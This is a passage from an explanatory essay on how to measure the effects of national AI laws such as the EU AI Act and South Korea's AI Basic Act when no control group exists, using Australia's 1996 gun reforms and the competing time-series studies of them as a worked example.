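# Evaluating One Country's AI Regulation Without a Control Group

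## What does it mean to say that a national AI law worked?

Policy evaluation is the study of what laws and public programmes change. Its most dependable tool is comparison. When a rule covers some people and leaves out similar people, an analyst can compare the two groups. A national law seldom allows this because it covers the whole country at once. The problem is especially hard for the general AI laws that a few governments have passed in the 2020s, because few countries are similar enough to compare, and the companies and models these laws address operate in many countries at the same time. Researchers who study guns have worked on the single-country problem for decades, and analysts of AI law can borrow their methods.

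Suppose a minister asks, two years on, whether the country's AI law changed anything. To answer, officials need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the law. A fall in complaints about automated decisions, or a rise in investment in AI start-ups, does not by itself show that the law had an effect. Complaints might have fallen anyway because the software improved. They can also rise after a law that works, if they would have risen further without it.

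### Effect and counterfactual

The effect of a law on some outcome is the difference between two quantities, both for the same country over the same period:

Effect = outcome with the law − outcome without the law

Evaluators call the second quantity the counterfactual, and the country that passed the law the treated country. The word "treated" comes from medicine, where the treated patients in a drug trial receive the drug and a control group of similar patients does not.

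South Korea had an AI law in force for most of 2026, so nobody can observe the counterfactual, a South Korea that went through the same months without one. Collecting more data will not change that. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. It applies to patients too, since nobody can both take a pill and not take it. Drug trials get around the problem by assigning many patients at random. If a coin toss decides which of a thousand patients get the drug, the average result in the control group is a fair estimate of how the treated patients would have done on average without it. A national law is a single case, and it is not assigned at random. Governments tend to legislate when a harm is growing or has just been in the news, so laws are often passed at unusual times.

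An analyst can, with luck, count the outcome with the law. The uncertainty is then all in the estimate of what would have happened without it, and any error in that estimate produces an equal error in the law's estimated effect. If the estimate is fifty cases too high, the analyst will credit the law with preventing fifty cases that would never have occurred.

There are two basic ways to estimate what would have happened without the law. One is to project the country's own past forward, and the other is to use places that did not pass the law as a comparison. The two can give different answers. Suppose a country records 200 cases of fraud by cloned voice in one year, 300 in the next and 400 in the third. It then requires labels on synthetic audio, and records 500 cases in the fourth year. A plain before-and-after comparison makes the law look harmful, because cases rose by 100. But cases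 were already rising by 100 a year, so projecting that trend forward gives 500 cases and an estimated effect of zero. Now suppose a neighbour with no such law also had 400 cases in the third year and then 600 in the fourth. If the first country would have had the same increase without the law, the law prevented 100 cases.

The treated country's figures can't settle which answer is right. The projection is reliable only if the old trend would have continued without the law, and a cheap new cloning tool released that year would have changed the trend. The neighbour is a good comparison only if fraud in both countries would have followed the same trend without the law, and if the law didn't affect the neighbour. The second condition is doubtful when one company sells the same product in both countries. Analysts call the formal version of the projection an interrupted time series. The two main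 methods that use comparison places are difference-in-differences and synthetic control.

A national AI law worked if it changed an outcome lawmakers cared about, in the direction they wanted, by enough to matter. A labelling law, for example, may put labels on nearly all synthetic audio and have no effect on fraud. Evaluators judge a law's effect against what would have happened without it, which seldom means a country with no rules at all. If the European Union had not passed its AI law, some of its members might well have written their own, and data-protection and consumer law would have stayed in place, so an unregulated Europe is the wrong comparison.

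### When does an AI law begin?

Every one of these estimates needs a date that divides "before" from "after", and AI laws offer several candidates.

The EU AI Act bans a short list of AI practices, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and adds separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but very little changed that day. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists 2 February 2025 as the date the bans began to apply and 2 August 2025 as the date for the general-purpose model rules. The requirements for high-risk systems, the core of the Act, were due to start in August 2026.

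The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Legislators cited the late arrival of technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. The same regulation banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and that ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It also keeps an exemption for most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, which will be covered only if their design changes significantly. This matters for measuring results because the law will reach the AI systems in use gradually, as new ones replace old.

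Enforcement has its own timetable. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, told its members that the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, gained its full investigative and enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. National supervision is patchier. By the summer of 2026, only a handful of member states, including Ireland, Italy and Latvia, had notified the Commission of their designated contact point, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

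The treated "country" here is a bloc of 27 states. The same law applies to all of them on the same dates, so Germany cannot serve as a control for France. Counting them as 27 separate tests of the law would also be a mistake, though differences in how they supervise it may one day give analysts some variation to work with.

The OECD's database entry *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces South Korea's AI Basic Act to a first bill in July 2020. The National Assembly merged 19 bills into one and passed it on 26 December 2024. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, providers must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, and must label output that people could mistake for reality. Developers of very large systems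 may also have to assess and reduce risks, and the criteria include training runs above 10²⁶ computing operations.

The science ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year for these duties, during which it will generally not investigate or fine companies unless a case involves serious harm such as loss of life. After that, a company could be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,400) for an unlabelled output, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*.

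The text of the Act has also kept changing. Digital Today reported that the National Assembly passed a first amendment on 30 December 2025, more than three weeks before the Act took effect. Part of that amendment came into force with the Act, and the rest, including measures to promote AI in the public sector, followed on 21 July 2026. In October, 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, reported that a further amendment had passed, which obliges publicly funded projects to share their training data. Members of the Assembly had meanwhile filed nine more amending bills in the six weeks to 3 August, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. More changes are likely, since 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reported that the government decided in November to revise the Act and other existing laws before writing new ones.

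| Possible start | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | April 2021 | July 2020 (first bill) |
| Passage | June 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | 22 January 2026 |
| First duties on companies | 2 February 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Enforcement | 2 August 2026 for the AI Office's full powers | January 2027 at the earliest, except for serious harm |
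| Main duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 22 January 2026, under the grace period |

The right row depends on how the analyst thinks the law acts. If companies respond to the threat of fines, the enforcement date is the natural choice. If they redesign products as soon as they can see what is coming, change may begin at passage or even at proposal, which evaluators call anticipation. An analyst who picks a later start date will then count years that already contain some of the law's effect as "before", and the estimate will be too small. A start date can also be too early. Someone who took August 2024 as the beginning of the EU AI Act and tracked discrimination by hiring software up to late 2026 would mostly be measuring a period before the relevant duties apply. The Commission had a mild version of this problem in its May 2026 review, when it concluded that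 it was too early to assess even the bans, which had applied for over a year.

The Korean Act is also hard to evaluate because it combines labelling rules with research funding, data centres and help for small firms. If AI investment in South Korea rises after January 2026, an evaluator could perhaps credit the Act as a whole, but would struggle to tell whether the labelling rules held investment back while the subsidies pushed it up.

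### Australia's gun laws as a test case

AI laws are too new to show how such disputes develop over decades, but Australia's 1996 firearm reforms are old enough and have most of the features an evaluator would want.

On 28 April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people and wounded 23 at Port Arthur, Tasmania. Twelve days later the federal, state and territory governments agreed on common reforms, the National Firearms Agreement (NFA). Reuter and Mouzos, in *Australia*, describe its main parts. It banned self-loading rifles, along with self-loading and pump-action shotguns, and stopped their import. Anyone who wanted another kind of gun had to show a genuine reason and fitness of character, store the gun securely and, if new to shooting, take safety training. Every state and territory was to license owners and register guns, replacing rules that had varied in strictness. Predavec,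 Grundy and Campbell (2025), in *Australian gun control*, also list a 28-day waiting period for purchases and a minimum age of 18 for licences. The new bans largely excluded handguns because the law already controlled them tightly.

The federal government bought the banned weapons at market value, funded by an extra 0.2 percent levy for national health insurance. Owners handed in 643,726 prohibited guns during 1996 and 1997, for roughly A$500 each. A later official tally reached 659,940, and most accounts round the figure to 650,000. Reuter and Mouzos estimate that this was about a fifth of all guns in the country, though they had to infer the total from a household survey because there was no reliable count. Guesses at the share of banned guns surrendered range from 40 to 80 percent.

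The governments announced the package on a single day, 10 May 1996, but introduced it in stages between June 1996 and August 1998. All the states had passed legislation by May 1997, and the buyback closed that September. Predavec and colleagues point out that the national firearms register, one of the original promises, still did not exist in May 2025. So even here, what counts as "the law" is partly a matter of definition, and 1996 is a convenient label for a process that took over two years. The massacre's victims also made up about a third of the country's firearm homicides in 1996, so anyone calculating the reform's effect has to decide how to treat those deaths.

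These problems are small compared with those in the AI cases. Australia is a single country with an identifiable moment of reform. It has no land border across which people could carry guns, and almost no domestic production for private buyers, so a national rule had a fair chance of changing what people could get. Officials also count the outcome carefully. The Australian Bureau of Statistics has figures for homicides, and separately for firearm homicides, going back to 1915, whereas no country has a century of comparable records on harm from AI.

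Australia has no control group for its National Firearms Agreement (NFA). Reuter and Mouzos conclude that an evaluation can cover only the country as a whole, because every state and territory joined. State-level data were thin in any case. New Zealand is a tempting comparison because it attended the police ministers' meeting that produced the agreement and then chose not to adopt it. The reforms also arrived together, so if deaths changed, an analyst cannot easily tell whether the bans, the buyback or the licensing rules were responsible. Researchers using much the same death records have disagreed for decades about whether the NFA saved any lives.

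## How can a country's own past serve as the comparison?

Because every Australian state and territory joined the National Firearms Agreement (NFA), researchers who wanted to measure its effect often had little to compare it with except the country's own earlier records. An interrupted time series suits that situation. The analyst collects monthly or yearly figures for the same outcome, extends the pattern from before the law past the law's date, and compares the extension with what happened. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, call this one of the most effective designs for researchers who cannot assign a treatment at random. Its weakness is that the same record can often support several different extensions.

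### Segmented regression

The usual tool is segmented regression. It fits a straight line to the years before the law and allows the line to jump, or change its slope, when the law begins:

Y(t) = b0 + b1·t + b2·D(t) + b3·(t − T)·D(t) + error

Y(t) is the outcome at time t, and T is the date of the law. D(t) is a switch that equals 0 before the law and 1 after it, so the terms containing D(t) only matter once the law is in force. The other terms measure the following:

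- b0 is the level of the outcome at time zero.
- b1 is the change per year before the law.
- b2 is the sudden jump or drop at date T.
- b3 is the change in slope, meaning how much faster or slower the outcome moves each year after the law than before it.
- The error is whatever the lines miss in a given year.

The counterfactual is the pre-law trend, b0 + b1·t, extended past T. The law's estimated effect at a later time t is the sum of the model's remaining terms, b2 + b3·(t − T).

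Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, applied the method to Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They used 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, such as heart attacks. Earlier evidence suggested that the short-term danger from secondhand smoke fades soon after exposure ends, so they expected an immediate drop and left out b3. Admissions fell by about 11 percent relative to the projection. After adjustments for the seasons and irregular counts, the 95 percent confidence interval was a fall of about 5 to 16 percent.

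They chose to model an immediate drop before fitting the model, and they advise other analysts to choose the form of the effect in advance too. A law might cause a jump, a change in slope, a delayed change or a temporary one. An analyst who tries them all and keeps whichever fits best will sometimes mistake random variation for an effect.

### An invented example

The following figures are invented. The rate of some harm falls in a straight line from 4.0 cases per 100,000 people in year 1 to 2.2 in year 10, when the country passes a law against it. In year 20 the rate is 0.7. Whether the law helped depends on how the analyst extends the first ten years:

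| Projection | Rate expected in year 20 | Actual rate | Apparent effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, down 0.2 a year | 0.2 | 0.7 | Harmful: 0.5 too high |
| Constant percentage, down about 6.4 percent a year | 1.13 | 0.7 | Helpful: 0.43 lower |
| No further change after year 10 | 2.2 | 0.7 | Very helpful: 1.5 lower |

The straight line reaches zero in year 21 and predicts minus 0.8 cases by year 25, so even a law that eliminated every case would do worse than the prediction. A constant-percentage decline never reaches zero, which is one reason analysts often work with the logarithm of a rate. The percentage curve isn't necessarily right either, but it makes sense if the same share of the remaining problem disappears each year, as might happen when people gradually scrap an old and dangerous machine.

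The last row may look too generous to the law, but in a 2006 post on his blog, the Australian economist John Quiggin asked why researchers should assume that a falling trend would have continued when nobody had explained the fall.

In practice, the ten years before the law would not show whether to use the straight line or the percentage curve. The two never differ by more than about 0.13 over that period, and the ordinary ups and downs of a real record would hide a gap that small. Both would fit the pre-law record nearly equally well, yet ten years after the law they are 0.93 apart.

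The example also shows why the equation contains (t − T). If the rate also fell in a straight line after the law, it fell by 0.15 a year instead of 0.2. Then b2 is 0, because the rate didn't jump in year 10, and b3 is +0.05, which adds up to the 0.5 in the table after ten years. The 2016 tutorial originally printed t in place of (t − T), and a 2020 corrigendum corrected it. With plain t, b2 measures the gap between the two lines at time zero. Here b2 would be −0.5, and a careless reader would conclude that the law immediately cut the rate by 0.5.

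### Forecasts and tests for a break

An ARIMA model (autoregressive integrated moving average) does not tie the record to a fixed line. It forecasts each year from the years just before it. One common version is:

change(t) = c + a·change(t − 1) + e(t) + m·e(t − 1)

Here change(t) is this year's figure minus last year's, and working with these differences is the "integrated" part. The constant c allows for a steady drift up or down, and a is the share of last year's change that carries over into this year's. e(t) is this year's unpredicted change, and m is how much of last year's unpredicted change still affects this year's figure. The analyst estimates c, a and m from the years before the law, forecasts the years after it, and checks whether the real figures fall outside the forecast's margin of error.

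The forecast's margin of error grows quickly. McPhedran and Baker, who had used ARIMA on Australian gun deaths, warn in *Enhancing Evidence-Based Policy* (2008) that the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes, particularly when the data are erratic. Suppose the invented rate's yearly changes had typically differed from their average by 0.2. In the simplest ARIMA model, with only drift, the forecast for year 20 is still about 0.2, but the 95 percent range runs from roughly −1.0 to 1.4, and is wider if the drift itself is uncertain. The actual 0.7 is well inside that range, so the record does not show whether the law helped or harmed.

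Miratrix (2020), in *Using Simulation to Analyze Interrupted Time Series Designs*, recommends showing this uncertainty by simulating many futures that the earlier record makes plausible, then checking whether the real path stands out from them.

Another approach is to test for a date when the pattern changed. If the date is known in advance, a Chow test splits the record there, fits each part separately, and checks whether the two fits improve on a single fit by more than chance would explain. If the date is unknown, the test is run at every possible date and the strongest result is kept. The strongest of thirty results will often look significant even when nothing changed, so it has to meet a higher threshold. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) illustrates this method with weekly pandemic deaths, finding breaks in May 2020 and March 2021.

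A break close to the law's date is evidence that the law had an effect, since the test wasn't given that date. Finding no break is weaker evidence against an effect, because these tests are good at detecting sudden changes and may miss an effect that builds up over several years. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (2026) offers a version that can spread a change across neighbouring dates, which suits laws with gradual effects better, but the analyst still has to work out which policy, if any, caused the change.

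### What else changed at the same time?

All of these methods assume that nothing else altered the outcome around the date of the law. Slow changes, such as an ageing population, cause little bias because the earlier trend already contains them, but sudden changes can be mistaken for an effect of the law. In the Italian case, hospitals had been introducing a more sensitive blood test for heart damage since 2000, and a change in diagnosis can alter the number of recorded cases without any change in people's health.

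Record-keeping can change too, and reforms often introduce new records. Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968), give the example of Prussia, where recorded suicides rose by 20 percent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over counting them from the local police. An AI law that requires companies to report incidents could likewise raise the number recorded.

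Comparing the country with a place that has no such law offers some protection against mistaking the effect of something else for the effect of the law. Shadish and colleagues describe a study of new driving laws in San Diego and Arizona. The trend in deaths changed after the laws, while El Paso, which had no new law, saw no similar change.

### Weak signals

Most simple statistical tests assume that each year's figure is independent of the others, but in most real records bad years tend to follow bad years. Statisticians call this autocorrelation. If half of each year's deviation carries over into the next, thirty yearly figures give about as much information about the average as ten independent ones. An analyst who ignores this will find significant effects too often. The usual remedy is to check whether the regression's leftover errors are correlated and, if they are, to switch to a method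 such as ARIMA.

Low counts can also cause the opposite mistake, missing a real effect. Suppose a country expects 16 deaths a year from some cause, and a law prevents a quarter of them, leaving an average of 12. Chance alone typically moves a count of 16 up or down by about 4. If the analyst credits the law only when chance would produce a count that low less than one time in twenty, the count has to fall to 9 or below. With a true average of 12, that happens in about one year in four, so a test based on a single year would miss the law's effect about three times out of four. With 1,600 expected deaths, the same 25 percent cut would be ten times the usual variation and easy to detect.

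A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Power rises with more observations, larger effects and steadier data, and there is no fixed minimum length for a record. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest simulating the study in advance when the record is short or the expected effect is small. If the simulation shows low power, we can learn very little about the law from a finding of "no significant effect". The rarest harms need different methods.

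A policy's effect is also harder to detect when it phases in slowly. Heart attack admissions can fall within weeks of a smoking ban, but lung cancer rates take years to change, and the delay varies so much that smoking rates would be a better outcome to track. The EU's high-risk rules will mostly reach AI systems as new ones replace old ones, so an analyst should expect a change in the outcome's slope and very little change on the first day.

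The estimate also depends on which year the record starts. More years give more statistical power, but only if they belong to the same trend. Suppose the invented record went back another ten years, with the rate flat at 4.0 throughout. A straight line through all twenty years before the law projects about 1.75 for year 20, compared with 0.2 from the shorter record, and the law now appears to have cut the rate by more than half. A plot would show that a single line fits these twenty years badly. Real records are seldom so clear, and a researcher with a preferred answer can usually find a reason to choose the starting year that produces it.

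### Regression to the mean

Governments often legislate after something terrible, and outcomes tend to improve after a terrible year whatever the government does, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a state averages 290 road deaths a year, with chance moving the total by 20 or 30 either way, and its governor acts only after a year above 320. The following year's total will probably be closer to 290 even if the policy is useless.

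Campbell and Ross studied Connecticut's crackdown on speeding. The state had 324 road deaths in 1955, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for 30 days, or 60 days for a second offence. He could enforce this because he appointed the local judges. Licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and Ribicoff said that saving forty lives showed the programme was "definitely worthwhile".

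The fall in deaths looks less impressive against the record for 1951 to 1959. Deaths had risen more than twice as much from 1954 to 1955 as they then fell, and the fall was barely larger than those in 1952, 1954 and 1958. The high death toll in 1955 probably prompted the crackdown, so deaths were likely to fall the next year anyway.

But the crackdown may still have worked. Campbell and Ross compared Connecticut with New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island. Rhode Island's death rate fell even more in 1956 without a crackdown, which weakens the governor's claim. But it then rose for three years, while Connecticut's kept falling and the gap between Connecticut and the four states combined widened. Regression to the mean can explain one good year after a bad one, but it doesn't easily explain a gap that keeps growing. On the most powerful statistical test, the probability of such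 a result by chance was between 5 and 7 percent. Campbell and Ross concluded that deaths had fallen steadily but that there was no clear proof the crackdown was the reason.

An extreme year can distort a projection, just as it can distort a before-and-after comparison. If the invented rate had spiked to 3.2 in year 10, the straight line would project about 1.09 for year 20 instead of 0.2, and the law would look helpful instead of harmful. Analysts could exclude the extreme year, but in the Australian case Quiggin thought that excluding Port Arthur begged the question, since the massacre had prompted the law.

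### Why AI outcomes are hard to project

Records of harm from today's AI systems go back a few years at most, and the technology improves at an uneven pace.

A past trend can change abruptly, and pretraining loss is one of the clearest examples. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to solve problems or follow instructions, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to these figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Anyone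 who had extended the old line would have been badly wrong within months, and could not have predicted the change from the earlier figures.

Extending the new line may be no safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that part of the curve's shape could come from how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the bend to OpenAI catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. If so, the fast decline could end once the company has caught up.

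Other measures of AI progress change pace at other times. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability. Progress on three of them sped up around 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several curves fitted about equally well, so Epoch AI could not determine the rate of growth. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. In a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist found that the speed-up came from OpenAI's models in 2024 and reached Anthropic's only in late 2025. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss can miss such gains because it leaves out reinforcement learning,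 the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

Statisticians have methods for short records. *Forecasted Treatment Effects* (2023) makes a separate forecast for each person or unit a policy affects and averages the results, which cancels many of the individual errors. A single country supplies only one forecast, so its error has nothing to cancel against. Even with many forecasts, the average would be wrong if they all missed the same change in trend.

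No AI law targets pretraining loss, but stronger models change how much people use AI and what fraudsters can do with it. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, within weeks of the bend that Cotra and colleagues found. If Korean complaints about synthetic audio start to rise faster in early 2026, an interrupted time series will place the change close to the start of the Act, but the complaint figures alone are not enough to tell whether the Act or the new models caused it.

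## Why did the same Australian death records give opposite answers?

From 2006 onward, several teams used largely the same official death counts to estimate whether Australia's 1996 gun reforms, the NFA, had saved lives. Some concluded that the reforms had prevented well over a hundred deaths a year, and others that they had prevented few or none. The teams disagreed mainly about what would have happened without the NFA and what a researcher can conclude from a test that finds no effect.

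Roughly four in five gun deaths in Australia are suicides. In 1996 there were 385 firearm suicides and 99 firearm homicides, 35 of them at Port Arthur. Both rates were already falling before that year. Firearm suicide fell from 3.5 deaths per 100,000 people in 1987 to 2.1 in 1996. Firearm homicide fell from 0.6 to 0.3 between 1987 and 1995, before the Port Arthur killings raised it in 1996.

### The forecast from 1979

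Baker and McPhedran (2007), in *Gun Laws and Sudden Death*, fitted separate ARIMA models, which forecast each year from the years just before it, to 1979–1996 death rates for firearm suicide, firearm homicide, accidental shootings, and suicide and homicide by other means. They then forecast the rates for 1997 to 2004 and tested whether the yearly differences between the forecast and actual rates averaged zero.

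Only firearm suicide fell clearly below its forecast, averaging 1.22 per 100,000 against a predicted 1.85. Firearm homicide averaged 0.27 against 0.28, a gap of about two deaths a year. Accidental gun deaths were above their forecast, but Baker and McPhedran warned against drawing conclusions from so few deaths.

They concluded that the buyback and the new restrictions had "no influence" on firearm homicide. They were more hesitant about suicide, because suicide by other means rose above its forecast range in 1997 and 1998 and then began to fall. The rise could mean that some people had switched methods, and the fall could mean that something else, such as better-funded prevention programmes, was reducing suicide in general. The Sydney Morning Herald reported a simpler message from Baker, that the policy had made no difference.

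Both researchers had ties to shooting organisations, which their critics often mention. But one of their choices favoured the law. They left the Port Arthur deaths in the 1996 figure so that nobody could accuse them of removing data to make the NFA look worse. A higher figure at the end of the pre-law record raises the forecast of deaths without the law, which makes the law look more effective.

### The longer record

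In *Weak Tests and Strong Conclusions* (2007), the economists Christine Neill and Andrew Leigh kept the same model and changed its inputs. Counts of gun deaths go back to 1915, and they objected that 1979 was a misleading starting year because gun deaths were then near a historic high. A trend that starts from a peak slopes down more steeply, so its forecast is lower and the law appears to have had less effect. In the model, firearm suicide falls by 0.087 a year when the record starts in 1979, by 0.024 when it starts in 1969, and by 0.006 when it starts in 1915.

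The table gives their forecasts of the average rate for 1997 to 2004. The "fewer deaths" columns convert the difference between the forecast and actual rates into deaths a year, assuming a population of 20 million.

| Pre-law record | Firearm suicide forecast | Fewer deaths a year | Firearm homicide forecast | Fewer deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–96, Baker and McPhedran | 1.85 | 126 | 0.28 | 2 |
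| 1979–96, Neill and Leigh's replication | 1.85 | 125 | 0.30 | 7 |
| 1979–96, logarithm of the rate | 1.94 | 142 | 0.34 | 14 |
| 1969–96 | 2.02 | 158 | 0.40 | 26 |
| 1915–96 | 2.47 | 247 | 0.45 | 36 |
| Actual rate, 1997–2004 | 1.23 | | 0.27 | |

Neill and Leigh wrote that the longer series implied about 250 fewer gun deaths a year, close to double the number implied by the original study. The 250 seems to cover only suicides, because their figures for suicide and homicide add up to slightly over 280, the total they use in their conclusion.

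The homicide result was unstable even before they changed the years. Using the same period and the same kind of model, but different software and slightly revised population figures, they got a homicide forecast of 0.30 instead of 0.28. This lowered the probability that the gap between the forecast and the actual rate arose by chance from 14 percent to about 2.5 percent, which changed the result from "not significant" to "significant".

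Their other main objection was that a death rate cannot fall below zero but the forecast could, which they called the resurrection problem. Baker and McPhedran had chosen ARIMA partly to avoid assuming a straight line. In Neill and Leigh's replication for firearm homicide, however, the share of last year's change that carries over came out at almost 0, and the weight on last year's unpredicted change came out at −1. The model then reduces to:

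change(t) = c + e(t) − e(t − 1)

Adding up the changes from year to year gives:

Y(t) = constant + c·t + e(t)

This is a straight line with random scatter around it. With c at −0.020 a year, the line reaches zero in about 2015 and then goes negative. Neill and Leigh put the date at 2010, which looks too early for that slope. Using the logarithm of the rate avoids negative rates, and it raised the number of homicides apparently prevented from 7 to 14 a year.

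Their long-series estimate also has a weakness, because its forecast of 2.47 for firearm suicide is higher than the actual 1996 rate of 2.10. The model assumes that a rate which had been falling for nine years would have climbed back towards its historical average, and about 70 of the 247 suicides prevented each year depend on that rebound. It could have happened, but nothing in the years just before the NFA suggested it.

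The very small probabilities in Neill and Leigh's paper, such as 2 in 10,000 for homicide, also need care. The test that both teams used checks whether eight yearly figures lay consistently below the central forecast line, without allowing for error in the line itself. Eight figures below a badly placed line will also produce a very small probability. Neill and Leigh did not rely much on these numbers. They wrote that time-series analysis alone could not settle the question, and that the evidence, if anything, suggested the NFA had reduced gun deaths.

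The 2008 review by McPhedran and Baker comes closest to an answer, but it does not name Neill and Leigh or defend the choice of 1979. On the resurrection problem, they replied that the lower limit of their homicide forecast stayed above zero until 2004, so the test could have detected a large enough fall. They conceded that there might be too few gun homicides for a test to detect an effect, but argued that researchers should assume no effect until convincing evidence appears, because wrongly announcing an effect is the worse mistake. They also pointed out that three studies of the trend, their own and two by researchers who had concluded in favour of the reforms, found no significant change in firearm homicide. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three studies used data starting in 1979.

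### Searching for a break without a date

In *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, Lee and Suardi (2008; journal version 2010) searched the records from 1915 to 2004 for a break at any date, without making a forecast. They tested whether the average yearly change in the logarithm of each rate had shifted.

Lee and Suardi ran three tests for breaks in the death records, and the results did not agree. The first, which looks for a single break, found one in firearm homicide in the early 1950s and none in firearm suicide. The second, which allows several breaks, found homicide breaks in 1951 and 1987. The third found a break in suicide in 1987 and none in homicide. None of the tests found a break in 1996 or 1997, and they concluded that the NFA had no large effect on either kind of death.

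Their own figures give reasons for doubt. The 90 percent confidence interval for the 1987 suicide break runs from 1978 to 2001, so it includes 1996, the year of the NFA. The average fall of 7.8 percent a year after the break also combines two different periods. Their published yearly rates, measured the same way, show firearm suicide falling by about 4.8 percent a year from 1987 to 1996 and about 11.5 percent a year from 1997 to 2004.

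More than half of that later fall came in 1997 and 1998. After that, the rate fell by about 6 percent a year, close to the old pace. A law that caused a single large drop without changing the trend would produce this pattern. A test for a lasting change in the yearly pace is badly suited to finding such a drop, because the pace is unusual for only two years.

David Hemenway, a public health researcher at Harvard, made a related objection in *How to find nothing* (2009). He mentions Lee and Suardi only in an endnote, where he argues that a test for a single break year can easily miss a policy that works with a delay or over several years. The paper mainly criticizes Baker and McPhedran's paper and a study of American gun shows. The gun-show study counted only deaths within four weeks and 25 miles of a show, and Hemenway estimated that this missed 98 percent of any possible effect.

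*The Australian Gun Buyback* (Harvard Injury Control Research Center, 2011) repeats the argument in its main text. Hemenway contributed to that bulletin, so it is not independent support, but the argument is sound because governments phased in the NFA over two years.

Both publications also report that firearm suicide fell by 43 percent and firearm homicide by 46 percent in two years, and that firearm suicide had not fallen so fast in any other two years since 1915. The suicide figure is striking, though the rate had also fallen by 41 percent between 1920 and 1922, long before the NFA. The homicide figure is much weaker evidence because it matches the change from 1996 to 1998, and the 1996 total includes the 35 people killed at Port Arthur. Without those deaths, the fall is about 17 percent.

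Hemenway's main argument against Baker and McPhedran is that a long decline may be the result of earlier interventions, so assuming it would have continued anyway can hide the effect of later ones. Deaths from infectious disease in the United States have been falling since 1900. An analyst who assumed that this fall would have continued anyway could conclude that chlorinated water, penicillin and vaccines made no difference, although they caused much of it. In Australia, Victoria had already tightened its gun laws in 1988.

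He overstated his objection when he wrote that even a firearm homicide rate of zero in 2004 would not have been low enough for Baker and McPhedran to find an effect. The lower limit of their forecast range was still above zero that year, as McPhedran and Baker had already said and Neill and Leigh's reading of the graph confirms. A narrower version of the objection holds, because the limit was so close to zero that the NFA would have had to eliminate nearly all gun homicides for the 2004 figure to fall below it.

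### Testing dates when nothing happened

If gun deaths had already begun to fall faster before the NFA, a test that compares the years before and after 1996 may credit the law with an older change. Linden and Yarnold, in *The Australian Gun Buyback Program and Rate of Suicide by Firearm*, therefore re-examined the suicide data for downward breaks before the buyback. The 1987 break that Lee and Suardi found is one candidate for such an earlier change.

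Ukert, Andreyeva and Branas (2017), in *Time series robustness checks*, applied a placebo test, which means running the same analysis where no law was passed. They tested the model from a 2016 study by Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones, which had found a faster decline in gun deaths after the reforms. Using only data from before 1996, they treated each year from 1990 to 1995 in turn as the start of the law. If the model were reliable, about 2 of their 36 tests should have come out significant by chance, but 19 did.

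The 19 results are less damning than they look because the tests use the same few years of data, so a single real change in the late 1980s could make most of the neighbouring dates look significant. Chapman and his colleagues would still have a serious problem, because their model cannot distinguish a decline that sped up in 1996 from one that had been speeding up for years. A significant result for 1996 is therefore weak evidence that the NFA was the cause.

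Choosing the date differently does not solve the problem either. In an earlier debate about American gun laws, Britt, Kleck and Bordua pointed out in *Avoidance and Misunderstanding* that trying many dates makes chance findings more likely, while settling on one is arbitrary.

### When other deaths fall too

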